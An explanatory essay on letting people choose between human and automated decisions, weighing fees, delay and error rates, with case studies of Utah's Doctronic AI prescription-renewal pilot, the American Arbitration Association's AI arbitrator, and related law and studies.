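# Choosing between a human and a machine decision: speed, cost and consent to the risk of error

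## What it means to choose between a human and a machine decision

Some services let the person affected by a decision choose whether a human or a computer program makes it. The program usually works faster or costs less. The decision may concern a loan, a prescription or a fine. The person choosing is the borrower, patient or driver, not the bank, clinic or court that buys the software.

In *Worse Than Human?*, the law professors Bambauer and Risch surveyed Americans about choosing between a human and a machine decision. In one hypothetical case, a police officer tickets a driver for failing to stop completely at a stop sign. The driver had made a "rolling stop", slowing almost to a standstill as most drivers do, and decides to contest the ticket. Only a civil fine is at stake. The local traffic court holds no trials for these cases and decides them from what the driver and the officer have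 submitted. Either a judge reviews the submissions and rules from experience, or a program processes them and rules from a set of built-in variables. The court randomly assigns the case to one or the other, and the driver may then keep that assignment or switch.

Bambauer and Risch varied the fine, the time to a ruling and the information about past accuracy. Only drivers who lose pay a fine, which is either $250 whoever decides, or $200 if the program decides and $300 if the judge does. Either the two rulings take equally long, or the program's comes in two hours and the judge's in five days. Respondents also read, separately for humans and for algorithms, that past decisions had been fairly accurate, fairly inaccurate or of unknown accuracy.

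This case makes the choice easier to examine because the two routes differ in little else. Neither offers a hearing, whereas in many real disputes the human route also gives people a chance to speak to someone, which they might want regardless of its effect on accuracy.

### The basic terms

A fine is a *significant decision*, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the term. Decisions about penalties, benefits, visas and tax bills have legal effects. Refusing an online credit application has a similarly serious effect, and decisions about jobs, housing or access to medical treatment can too. Film recommendations usually aren't significant decisions. Another of Bambauer and Risch's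 cases, in which a coffee shop picks the winner of a small gift card, presumably isn't one either. The same decision may be trivial for one person and serious for another, and the ICO tells organisations that cannot reliably separate the two groups to protect everyone.

A *solely automated decision* is one in which no human plays a meaningful part before it takes effect. The ICO counts human involvement as meaningful only if a suitably trained person considers the relevant facts, has the authority to change the outcome, and does this in every case while change is still possible. Spot checks don't count, and neither does having designed the system. A personnel manager who reviews the clocking-in data before deciding to warn a late employee is meaningfully involved. If a bank's algorithm sets credit limits and a person looks only when a customer challenges the result, the decision is solely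 automated. By the same reasoning, the program's ruling on the ticket is solely automated even if a judge is available to hear an appeal. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) applies the label to simple systems too, so the program doesn't have to use AI.

The two options are the *machine track* and the *human track*. The line between them is blurry, since a judge may consult a risk score and a program may pass hard cases to a clerk. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such choices, predicts that mixed human-and-AI decision makers will blur it further. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that when a human gets involved matters more than whether one does. One workable approach is to name the track after whoever settles the individual case. A judge who sees a program's score is then still on the human track, provided that the judge is free to depart from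 the score and really uses that freedom.

The *error rate* is the share of cases decided wrongly. It doesn't show how many errors go each way, which matters a great deal to the person choosing. Suppose a program decides 1,000 contested tickets and gets 50 wrong, a 5% error rate. In 40 of the 50 it fines a driver who should have won (a wrongful refusal of the challenge), and in 10 it lets off a driver who should have lost (a wrongful approval). A program with the opposite split has the same error rate but is much better for a driver with a good case. Designers can shift this balance because, as Huq notes, they can weight the two kinds of error differently when they measure performance.

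Both people and machines will make some errors. Some systems use profiling, which predicts things about a person from patterns in data. The ICO warns that profiling will always have a margin of error, and that what is true of most of a population may not be true of the individual. Counting errors also requires a right answer, and some questions are partly a matter of judgement. For example, two careful judges could disagree about whether a rolling stop is close enough to a stop.

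The *default* is the track a person gets by doing nothing. In the survey chance sets it; in practice the provider usually will.

The agreement itself can be explicit consent or a waiver. *Explicit consent*, in data protection law, is an express, specific, informed and freely given agreement that the person can withdraw. A *waiver* is an agreement to give up a right in advance, such as the right to a human decision or to an appeal. An organisation obtains a waiver so that, unlike consent, it still holds if the person later wants the right back.

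### Three forms of choice, and a ban

Providers and lawmakers can arrange the choice in three ways. They can also remove it by keeping machines out of a type of decision altogether. For the traffic ticket the arrangements would look like this:

| Arrangement | If the driver does nothing | What the driver can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-in | A judge decides | Ask for the program beforehand |
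| Opt-out | The program decides | Refuse the program beforehand and get a judge |
| Human appeal | The program decides | Ask a judge to review the ruling afterwards |
| Ban on machine decisions | A judge decides | Nothing, as there is no machine track |

The survey uses a hybrid design in which drivers the court assigns to the judge can opt in to the program, and drivers assigned to the program can opt out.

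Legal writing on the subject mostly concerns the right to opt out of a machine decision or appeal it. Huq finds both forms in his survey of European and American law. He reads the central European provision, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a broad opt-out on its face, with an exception for explicit consent that works like an opt-in. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, related rights now exist in some US states and in China.

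The forms differ in what the person knows when choosing. Under an opt-in or an opt-out, the driver chooses before the ruling and has only general information, such as price, speed and past accuracy. A driver deciding whether to appeal is better informed, because they know the result and perhaps the reasons. But by then a wrong decision may already have done its damage. Appeals also come only from people who lost, so in the invented example above, some of the 40 wrongly fined drivers will ask for a judge, but the 10 who wrongly escaped a fine will not. An appeal doesn't help a person who objects to having a machine decide at all, because the machine has already decided.

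A provider can combine the forms and add handovers that the person doesn't choose. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals (2026)* describes a pilot scheme in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Patients opt in by using the service. But the system defers to a clinician when it is uncertain or detects something unusual, according to Medical Economics (2026), and patients whose requests it does not clear can get a free video visit with a physician. This handover may well make the service safer, but it depends on the system flagging a problem, so it does little for a patient whose case the system gets wrong with high confidence.

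A ban, by contrast, applies whatever the person wants. Huq's early example is a French law of 1978. It prohibited courts from basing any decision that appraises human conduct on automatic processing that describes a person's profile or personality, and a second clause extended the rule to administrative decisions. Huq found no sign that anyone ever applied it to machine learning. Even a ban can be unclear in scope. The French wording would probably prohibit a program that inferred a driver's character from unpaid bills, but it might allow one that only compared the driver's statement with the officer's. Where the ban does apply, a driver who would gladly take the program's two-hour ruling and smaller fine cannot choose them. Ethicists disagree about whether the law should overrule such a preference.

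### What the person agrees to

Huq thought private firms might come to collect consent to machine decisions routinely, presumably with a tick-box. A tick or click is weak evidence of what the person agreed to, because it may indicate any of four agreements, and a provider may assume the person meant more of them than they did.

In the narrowest sense, choosing a machine decision means agreeing to the method of decision. The driver accepts that a program will apply its variables to the papers and that no judge will look at them first. When Bambauer and Risch tell respondents that the program's accuracy is unknown, switching to the program can mean little more than this.

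A driver needs more information to agree to a known chance of error. In the invented example, 4 in every 100 contested tickets end in a wrongful fine. A driver who knows this and still picks the program for the smaller fine has accepted a specific risk, which a driver told only that the program is "fairly accurate" could not do. The judge also makes mistakes, so a driver who insists on a human accepts a chance of error too, possibly one that nobody has measured.

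Accepting the chance of a mistake is different from agreeing that the mistake should stand. A patient who goes into surgery knowing the infection rate still expects treatment for an infection. Giving up the right to appeal is therefore a further step, and it increases the risk a person accepts. If wrongly fined drivers can go to a judge, some of those 4 in 100 will get their money back; otherwise, all 4 fines are final. Providers have an obvious reason to want people to give up this right, since appeals use up the human time that the machine track was meant to save.

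The last possible agreement is a *release of liability*, a promise not to claim compensation if the service causes harm. An appeal changes the decision, while compensation pays for the harm it caused in the meantime. In the traffic ticket case, a refund repairs nearly all the harm, so the appeal matters most. In another of Bambauer and Risch's cases, a person applies for a $20,000 car loan. If the bank wrongly refuses it and reverses itself a month later, the applicant gets the loan but may have gone a month without a car they needed. Now suppose that a program renews a prescription for a drug the patient should have stopped taking. The patient got what they asked for, so they have no reason to appeal. Once the drug has done harm, only compensation is of any use, because overturning the decision would come too late.

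A person can give any of these agreements without giving the next. Some of them may also not be enforceable, because a *non-waivable right* stays in force whatever the person has agreed to. If the right to appeal is non-waivable, a driver could validly choose the program and accept its error rate, and could still appeal even after signing that right away in the same click.

### Why the question arises now

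The French law shows that the legal worry is nearly half a century old, but the economics are newer. On 11 November 2026 Google released the Gemini Decisions API, a service for quick judgements that can answer up to 1,000 questions about one set of documents in a single request. The Tribune's *Google expands Gemini ecosystem with faster, lower-cost decision-making API* gives the response time as 150 to 250 milliseconds and the price as $0.10 per million input tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to bill for text. Mynavi News' *Google、判断・分類向け「Gemini Decisions API」公開 1リクエストで最大1,000問* (2026) lists OpenAI's rival service at the same price and those of Microsoft and TypeSafe AI at $0.042. At $0.10 per million tokens, processing a case file of 16,000 tokens, or dozens of pages, costs about a sixth of a cent.

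Google built the service for jobs such as checking policies and routing queries, so its price is not a good guide to the full cost of ruling on a person's loan or fine. The Utah pilot gives a better idea of that cost because it includes the work around the decision, which costs dollars even when the decision itself costs almost nothing. Patients pay $4 per renewal, which the company says covers identity checks and fetching medical records, according to Medical Economics.

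Human time has not become cheap in the same way. Mole (2026) reported in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* that, outside the pilot, Doctronic lets patients across the United States chat with its "AI doctor" for free and charges $39 for a video appointment with a licensed physician. Airlines have charged separately for human help for a while, though for a service and not for a decision. *Would you pay extra to talk to a human when travel plans go wrong?*, in The Spokesman-Review, lists phone booking fees from $15 at Alaska Airlines to $50 at American, while Delta and Southwest generally charge nothing. When human and machine decisions differ this much in cost, a provider can present the difference as a discount for accepting the machine or as a surcharge for a person.

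Waiting times are another reason to automate decisions. Utah introduced its scheme partly because of a shortage of doctors, and the ICO lists quicker decisions on large volumes of information among the main benefits of automation. Britain has also relaxed its law. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the old rules as a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. The rules in force since 5 February 2026 are more permissive but include safeguards.

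A cheap machine track can still take up a lot of human time. According to figures Doctronic gave the state, cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September 2026. Part of the reason may be that the pilot's rules require physicians to check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy.

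## How to weigh speed and price against the risk of error

A person who can choose either track can compare them by working out what each is likely to cost. The expected cost of a track is:

expected cost = fee + (days waited × cost per day) + error rate × (1 − share of errors later corrected) × loss from an error

The fee is the price of the decision. The cost per day is what the person loses while waiting for an answer, such as taxi fares while they wait for a car loan. The error rate is the chance that the decision wrongly goes against them. The formula counts only errors that no appeal or review corrects, and the loss is what such an error costs the person. "Expected" means the average over many such decisions, so hardly anyone pays exactly this amount.

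The error rate is the easiest term to get wrong. In the traffic court example, the program wrongly fined 40 drivers out of 1,000. If only 400 of the 1,000 deserved to win, a driver with a good case has a 10% chance of a wrongful fine (40 out of 400), not 4%. For a prescription renewal, the error to count may be a wrongful approval.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An applicant with a good case can choose a machine or a human decision. The machine decision costs $20, takes one day and carries a 6% chance of wrongful refusal. The human decision costs $120, takes 30 days and carries a 4% chance of wrongful refusal. Each day of waiting costs the applicant $2, and nobody corrects errors later.

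| | Machine track | Human track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | $20 | $120 |
| Waiting | $2 | $60 |
| Expected loss from errors, if a refusal costs $3,000 | $180 | $120 |
| **Total at a $3,000 loss** | **$202** | **$300** |
| Expected loss from errors, if a refusal costs $10,000 | $600 | $400 |
| **Total at a $10,000 loss** | **$622** | **$580** |

The machine saves the applicant $158 in fees and waiting but adds two percentage points to the risk of error. The two tracks cost the same when an error would lose the applicant $7,900, because 2% of that is $158. The machine is the better deal if the loss would be smaller, and the human is if it would be larger.

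The break-even point changes a lot when the other terms do. If waiting costs $10 a day instead of $2, the break-even point rises to $19,500. If appeals correct half the errors on both tracks, it doubles to $15,800. If appeals correct half of the machine's errors but none of the human's, the machine track is cheaper however large the loss, because only 3% of its decisions stay wrong.

It is also a simplification to assume that each day of delay does the same harm. A patient with three weeks of tablets left can safely wait two weeks for a renewal, but could be seriously harmed by waiting two months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) treats delay itself as a health risk. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas the Doctronic system could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. The memo cites an estimate that links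 about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Patients stop taking medicines for many reasons, so faster renewals would prevent only some of those deaths, and nobody yet knows how many. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many medicines without a doctor's approval, which makes a short wait less dangerous.

### Which track makes more errors

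The human had the lower error rate in the example, but often doesn't in practice. In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Lobel (2024) complains that people debating AI dwell on its failures in absolute terms and rarely compare them with how well humans do the same job. When critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record, the Utah office similarly noted that covering doctors often approve refills with little review of recent tests, and that pharmacists give emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. The office also conceded that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can talk to the patient face to face and may remember them.

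Heart monitoring is a clear case in which relying on people carries the greater risk. Patients wear a monitor for days or weeks, and technicians usually search the recording for dangerous rhythms before a doctor sees anything. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI model with 167 certified technicians on recordings from 14,606 patients. Panels of cardiologists then judged a random sample of 5,235 events. The technicians missed a critical arrhythmia in 44.3 of every 1,000 patients and the AI in 3.2. These rates are low partly because most patients had no critical arrhythmia. Of the critical arrhythmias that did occur, the technicians missed about one in five and the AI about one in seventy.

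The AI raised more false alarms than the technicians, at 12 per 1,000 days of recording against 5. Under the system that Johnson and colleagues propose, a doctor would check every episode the AI flags, so most false alarms would take up some of the doctor's time. Nobody would check the rest of the recording, which is why the AI's low miss rate matters so much. The technicians' disadvantage was largest on recordings of eight days or more, perhaps because they had more to review.

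Breast screening has the strongest trial, though it doesn't compare a human with a machine working alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI sorted the scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. With AI, fewer cancers came to light between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but this difference could be due to chance.

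The trial tested radiologists using AI, so a woman deciding whether to let AI read her scan alone can't rely on those numbers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in a separate trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about as many cancers as standard reading (0.98 times as many, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04).

Courts make plenty of errors on routine cases. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff are then the only check on the claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments that the Los Angeles court had granted to debt buyers. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, and that in 10% the court should have reduced the amount.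 Staff there spend about four minutes on each case.

The same researchers then gave 66 law students up to ten minutes per case, with or without an AI assistant. The AI's own recommendations were more accurate than the unaided students on all seven legal requirements. For example, the AI was right 87% of the time on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, compared with 78% for the students. Students who had the AI's help were more accurate than both the AI alone and the unaided students on six of the seven. The students were new to the work, which may make the AI look better by comparison, but they also had more time than court staff do. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed.

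Bail is a counterexample. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a simple risk score, based on age and criminal history, for a randomly chosen subset of arrested people. In cases where the judge didn't see the score, following it would have meant cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge imposed it on 25%. The paper estimates that following the score alone would have led to more errors than leaving the decision to the judge, particularly more bail for people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since 2024.

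Human judges also perform poorly in the bail research. The review *Man and machine* (2026) includes a study in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

These results don't support a general rule about which track is safer. A person needs both error rates for their own kind of decision, and a provider's overall figure may not help much. Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). But in the first five months of the Utah pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the other 9%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* also reports that the AI passed 28% of all cases to a physician, and that physicians thought 31% of these handovers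 overcautious. So in every 100 requests there were six or seven renewals that a doctor would have held back, which could harm a patient, and about nine unnecessary handovers, which mainly waste time.

Even these rates measure disagreement rather than error, since the physicians may sometimes have been wrong. They also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has begun an independent review.

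### Average and personal error rates

An accurate average error rate can still mislead the person choosing. Suppose the system in the worked example works less well for the applicant's group, so their chance of a wrongful refusal is 12%. At a $3,000 loss, the machine track now costs them $382, against $300 for the human. The break-even loss falls from $7,900 to $1,975. If one applicant in ten is in this group and everyone else faces a rate of about 5.3%, the provider could still truthfully advertise a 6% error rate.

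Gaps of this kind exist in real lending. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lender. The lender's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, so women probably paid more than their record justified. The audit covered loan pricing, so it doesn't show who was wrongly refused a loan. As fair lending law requires, the model didn't use race or gender, but the researchers showed that including them would have corrected the problem. A program can therefore treat a group differently without data on who belongs to it.

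A higher-than-average error rate for someone's type of case isn't enough reason to avoid the machine, because people may find the same cases hard. Dense breast tissue, for example, makes cancers harder to see on a scan. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI detected 71.1% of cancers in women with extremely dense breasts, below the 80.5% average, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). But radiologists without AI detected only 60%. These women had more to gain from AI than the average participant did, even though it worked less well for them. Likewise, if human reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of people like the applicant above, the human track costs $480, and the machine track is still cheaper at $382.

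Often nobody has measured the error rate for people like the one being judged. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the Swedish researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity. A woman therefore can't look up how well the system works for her ethnic group. Some checks are easy to run, however. Worledge and colleagues replaced the debtors' names in 155 court files with names typical of different races and genders, and the AI's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. That rules out a large effect of names, but not of addresses or spending patterns.

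### What the formula leaves out

The formula works badly for irreversible harm, such as a stroke, because when the loss entered is very large, tiny differences in the error rate decide the answer. With a loss of $5 million, one extra error in 10,000 decisions adds $500 to the expected cost of each decision, and few providers can measure their errors that finely. Utah's pilot instead excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine lab monitoring. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed also excluding flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. For certain blood thinners, it wanted the system to ask about bleeding before each refill and send any worrying answer to a physician.

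Many people would also rather pay a little more than face a larger chance of a big loss, which is why they buy insurance. If a wrongful refusal costs $7,500, the machine track in the worked example has an expected cost of $472 and the human track $480. Plenty of people would accept the extra $8 in expected cost to cut their chance of losing $7,500 from 6% to 4%, so their break-even loss is lower than $7,900.

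Machines may also repeat each other's errors, so a second opinion from another machine may be worth much less than it seems. Someone whom one bank wrongly refuses can apply to another, and if the two banks' errors are independent, a 6% error rate at each gives only a 0.36% chance of two wrongful refusals. But AI models tend to go wrong on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one AI model made on a test called HealthBench. Three language models from other developers gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if the errors were independent. If lenders' programs overlapped to that degree, the chance of two wrongful refusals would be about 3.3%, roughly nine times higher.

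A machine can also repeat the same error across many people. A critic of the Utah pilot told Fortune that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. Scale matters more to a regulator than to the person choosing, whose own risk is the same whether ten people use the system or ten million. However, repeated errors can be easier to find and fix. Lobel includes the ability to trace failures and learn from them among the things to compare when choosing between people and machines.

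Published error rates may also hold only when nobody is trying to cheat. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring manager who adds false records to a system's training data so that it favours certain applicants. The other applicants would face a higher risk than any earlier test had shown. In Utah, outside testers found potential weaknesses in the Doctronic system when users deliberately tried to misuse it. The state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident about three months into the pilot. Officials can be flattered or bribed too, but a trick that works on a program may keep working until somebody notices, whereas the next official may not fall for it.

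Finally, the formula puts no price on being heard by another person. Bosri and colleagues asked 777 Americans about decisions on insurance, jobs, prison sentences and mortgages, and those who favoured human decisions often mentioned context and things that numbers can't capture. The law professor Eric Posner has found that AI models apply some legal rules more consistently than human judges do, and with fewer mistakes. He still wants a person to settle close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." His remark comes from a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

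Being heard can also make the decision better, and that part of its value belongs in the error rate. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined 461 online urgent-care visits. Reviewers rated the AI's initial advice optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67%, though the reviewers knew which was which. The physicians were better at adapting when new information came up during the conversation. Any remaining value in being heard is a matter of taste, and the person choosing can put their own price on it. At a $3,000 loss, the human track in the worked example costs $98 more than the machine, so an applicant who would pay more than that to have a person decide should choose the human.

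## Where people are offered the choice today

Few services let the person affected choose a machine for a significant decision, and most that offer this choice still keep a human in the process. An arbitration service for building disputes and the Utah prescription pilot, both American, are two of the clearest examples. In German tax assessment and at the US border, the machine is the default, but at least some people can ask for an official instead.

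### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

In arbitration, a private alternative to court, two sides agree to accept a neutral arbitrator's ruling, called an award. Courts rarely overturn awards. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has administered more than eight million cases since 1926, launched its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle from the documents, without a hearing. The association trained the system on its past construction awards and on examples that experts labelled.

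Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 for a finished job and the main contractor refuses to pay because the roof leaks. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, both companies must agree to use the service, or the case goes through ordinary arbitration. Each company submits its arguments, its evidence and the law it relies on. The AI summarises this material, and the companies check and correct the summaries. The AI then writes up the whole case, with a timeline, each side's position and the main issues, and the companies can comment on this write-up for the arbitrator.

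After that, the companies no longer see what the AI produces. It summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator, who edits the summaries. It then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback. Finally, it drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The roofer can therefore correct the AI if it misreads an invoice, but not if it draws the wrong conclusion from one. Only the arbitrator can catch that mistake, and the companies cannot tell how much of the draft the arbitrator changed.

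The roofer who opts in to the AI arbitrator agrees to let a machine prepare the decision, but a human arbitrator settles each case. Despite the name, the decision is not solely automated, so it counts as a human one as long as the arbitrator really reviews the case.

The association puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. It has separately projected that cases would take 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 days in ordinary arbitration. That projection implies a time saving of 40–50%, about twice what the association reports from its early results. All these figures are the association's own, and it doesn't say how many cases the percentages are based on, what the error rate is, or how often arbitrators depart from the AI's draft.

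Requiring both parties to opt in also lets either one keep the case on the slower track. The roofer, who is waiting for $40,000, gains from a faster ruling, but the contractor, who is holding the money, may prefer a slow one and refuse. The lower cost may still persuade the contractor, since both sides usually pay fees.

When it launched the service, the association planned to extend it to other industries, case types and higher-value claims, and later to disputes with several parties or across borders. In 2026 it still described the service as being for two-party, documents-only construction cases. It listed nine arbitrators on the panel, which suggests that the number of cases is still modest. It has added a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to show lawyers how an arbitrator might view their case before they file it. The result is not binding, so one side can use the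 simulator without the other's agreement.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's service in Utah comes closer to offering a machine decision for a low fee. State law allows only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions, so the company needed special permission. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft". The state's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions by AI if the company follows the agreed procedure. The permission lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Doctronic was still offering the service in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the permission.

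A patient who is running out of blood pressure tablets creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with the patient's name and Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and lab tests. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days and tells the pharmacist that the renewal comes from an AI system. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

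Prescription records show what the patient has been taking but not how they are now, so the AI relies heavily on the patient's own answers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in May 2026 that this missing information matters most in chronic illness, where a patient's kidney function or blood pressure may have changed since the last appointment. It recommended that Doctronic invite each patient, on their first or second visit, to release their health records or take a free telehealth appointment. Patients could decline both but would have to give a reason. The office decided against making this compulsory because that would shut out some people without a regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. Patients who decline would be accepting a decision based on less information, and nobody has measured how much that adds to the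 risk of error.

### Price, drugs and consent

The $4 fee doesn't cover the medicine, but it costs a patient $35 less than a video visit to one of the company's doctors, according to Doctronic's *Prescription refills without the wait*. The saving is smaller for patients whose own doctor renews prescriptions without charging for a visit. The state agreement sets no price, and Doctronic has called the fee temporary. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the fee may fall as the service grows, and that insurers might cover it or patients might pay for an annual membership instead. For now, $4 is a poor guide to the long-run price because doctors are still checking the AI's work.

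Most of the 192 entries on the agreement's drug list are medicines for chronic conditions, and many are contraceptives. But the total overstates the AI's authority, because it includes vitamins, melatonin, aspirin and other products that Americans can buy without a prescription. The list also includes some riskier drugs. For three blood thinners, the Utah office proposed limiting the first supply to 30 days, requiring a doctor's visit after about 90 days and having a doctor review the case twice a year after that. Under these rules, patients would use the machine between appointments, not instead of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that one drug has come off the list, presumably flecainide, the heart rhythm drug that the office wanted to exclude.

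Before the AI discusses the renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient who runs the service, that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state. The patient must then select "I agree". The required disclosures don't include an error rate, so the patient can agree to let the AI decide without knowing how likely a mistake is.

The patient may ask for a doctor's review at any point, and the agreement requires the company to present this option clearly throughout. Pharmacists can also send any renewal to a doctor. But if the system cannot verify the patient or the prescription, the agreement provides for a technical support email address. A patient wrongly turned away at this stage may therefore not reach a doctor, and the mistake would probably not appear in figures comparing the AI's clinical decisions with doctors'.

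### How much doctors still check

For now a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The agreement sets out three phases:

- In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal beforehand.
- In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every renewal afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors check a monthly sample of 5–10%.

Becker's Hospital Review gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the signed agreement counts patients, without dividing them by class. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) makes phase two conditional on consistent safety in phase one, as well as reaching 250.

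The pilot was still in phase one in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Anyone who has opted in so far has therefore received a decision that the AI prepared and a doctor made, much like the parties to the AI arbitration. That would change in phase two, when a doctor might find a mistake only after the pharmacy has handed over the tablets, in time to limit the harm but perhaps too late to prevent it. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of only 10% of cases, which would protect patients less than the full review in the agreement.

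The timing of these checks was central to a dispute in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called on the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address phase three, when most renewals would reach patients without a doctor's review. The state will have to use the error data to justify that phase.

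### What the error data show

In the first five months, the reviewing doctors held back 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, or six or seven in every 100 requests. A second doctor then reviewed these. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases, so the second doctor approved about two-thirds of those held back. In about two of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither doctor would approve on the information available.

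The 97% figure probably overstates the AI's performance. The second doctors apparently looked only at renewals that the first had held back, so their review could remove disagreements but could not find any among the approved renewals. In a fairer comparison, from the state's presentation to the medical board, the doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

The disagreements also seem to have been fairly harmless. Doctronic rated those from the early months on a published scale of medical risk and put none above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Because the company was rating its own system, the independent evaluation will matter more. The office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had left most of those measurements for later phases, though people had told it they liked the round-the-clock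 service and the choice of languages.

### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic's terms have changed since the pilot began. In May 2026 the Utah office found that the terms excluded all liability for malpractice and limited any claim to $200 or the last six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would have needed more than 50 renewals in six months to claim more than $200. The office asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and to stop applying the limit to renewals in the pilot.

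The version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* in use in November 2026 is much better for patients. It treats each renewal as the medical act of a named doctor, whether or not that doctor has looked at it. It also replaces the $200 limit with the limits of the relevant insurance. This still falls short of what the office asked for, because a cap remains and the terms don't state its size. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, but the state agreement doesn't require such insurance.

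Patients who select "I agree" also accept individual arbitration in place of most lawsuits and give up the right to join a class action. They can opt out of both terms by mailing a letter to the company within 30 days. The state agreement does not change an injured patient's legal remedies, but it also does not settle how far the company's own terms could limit them. It is also unclear who would be liable. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have yet to decide whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

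### More pilots in Utah

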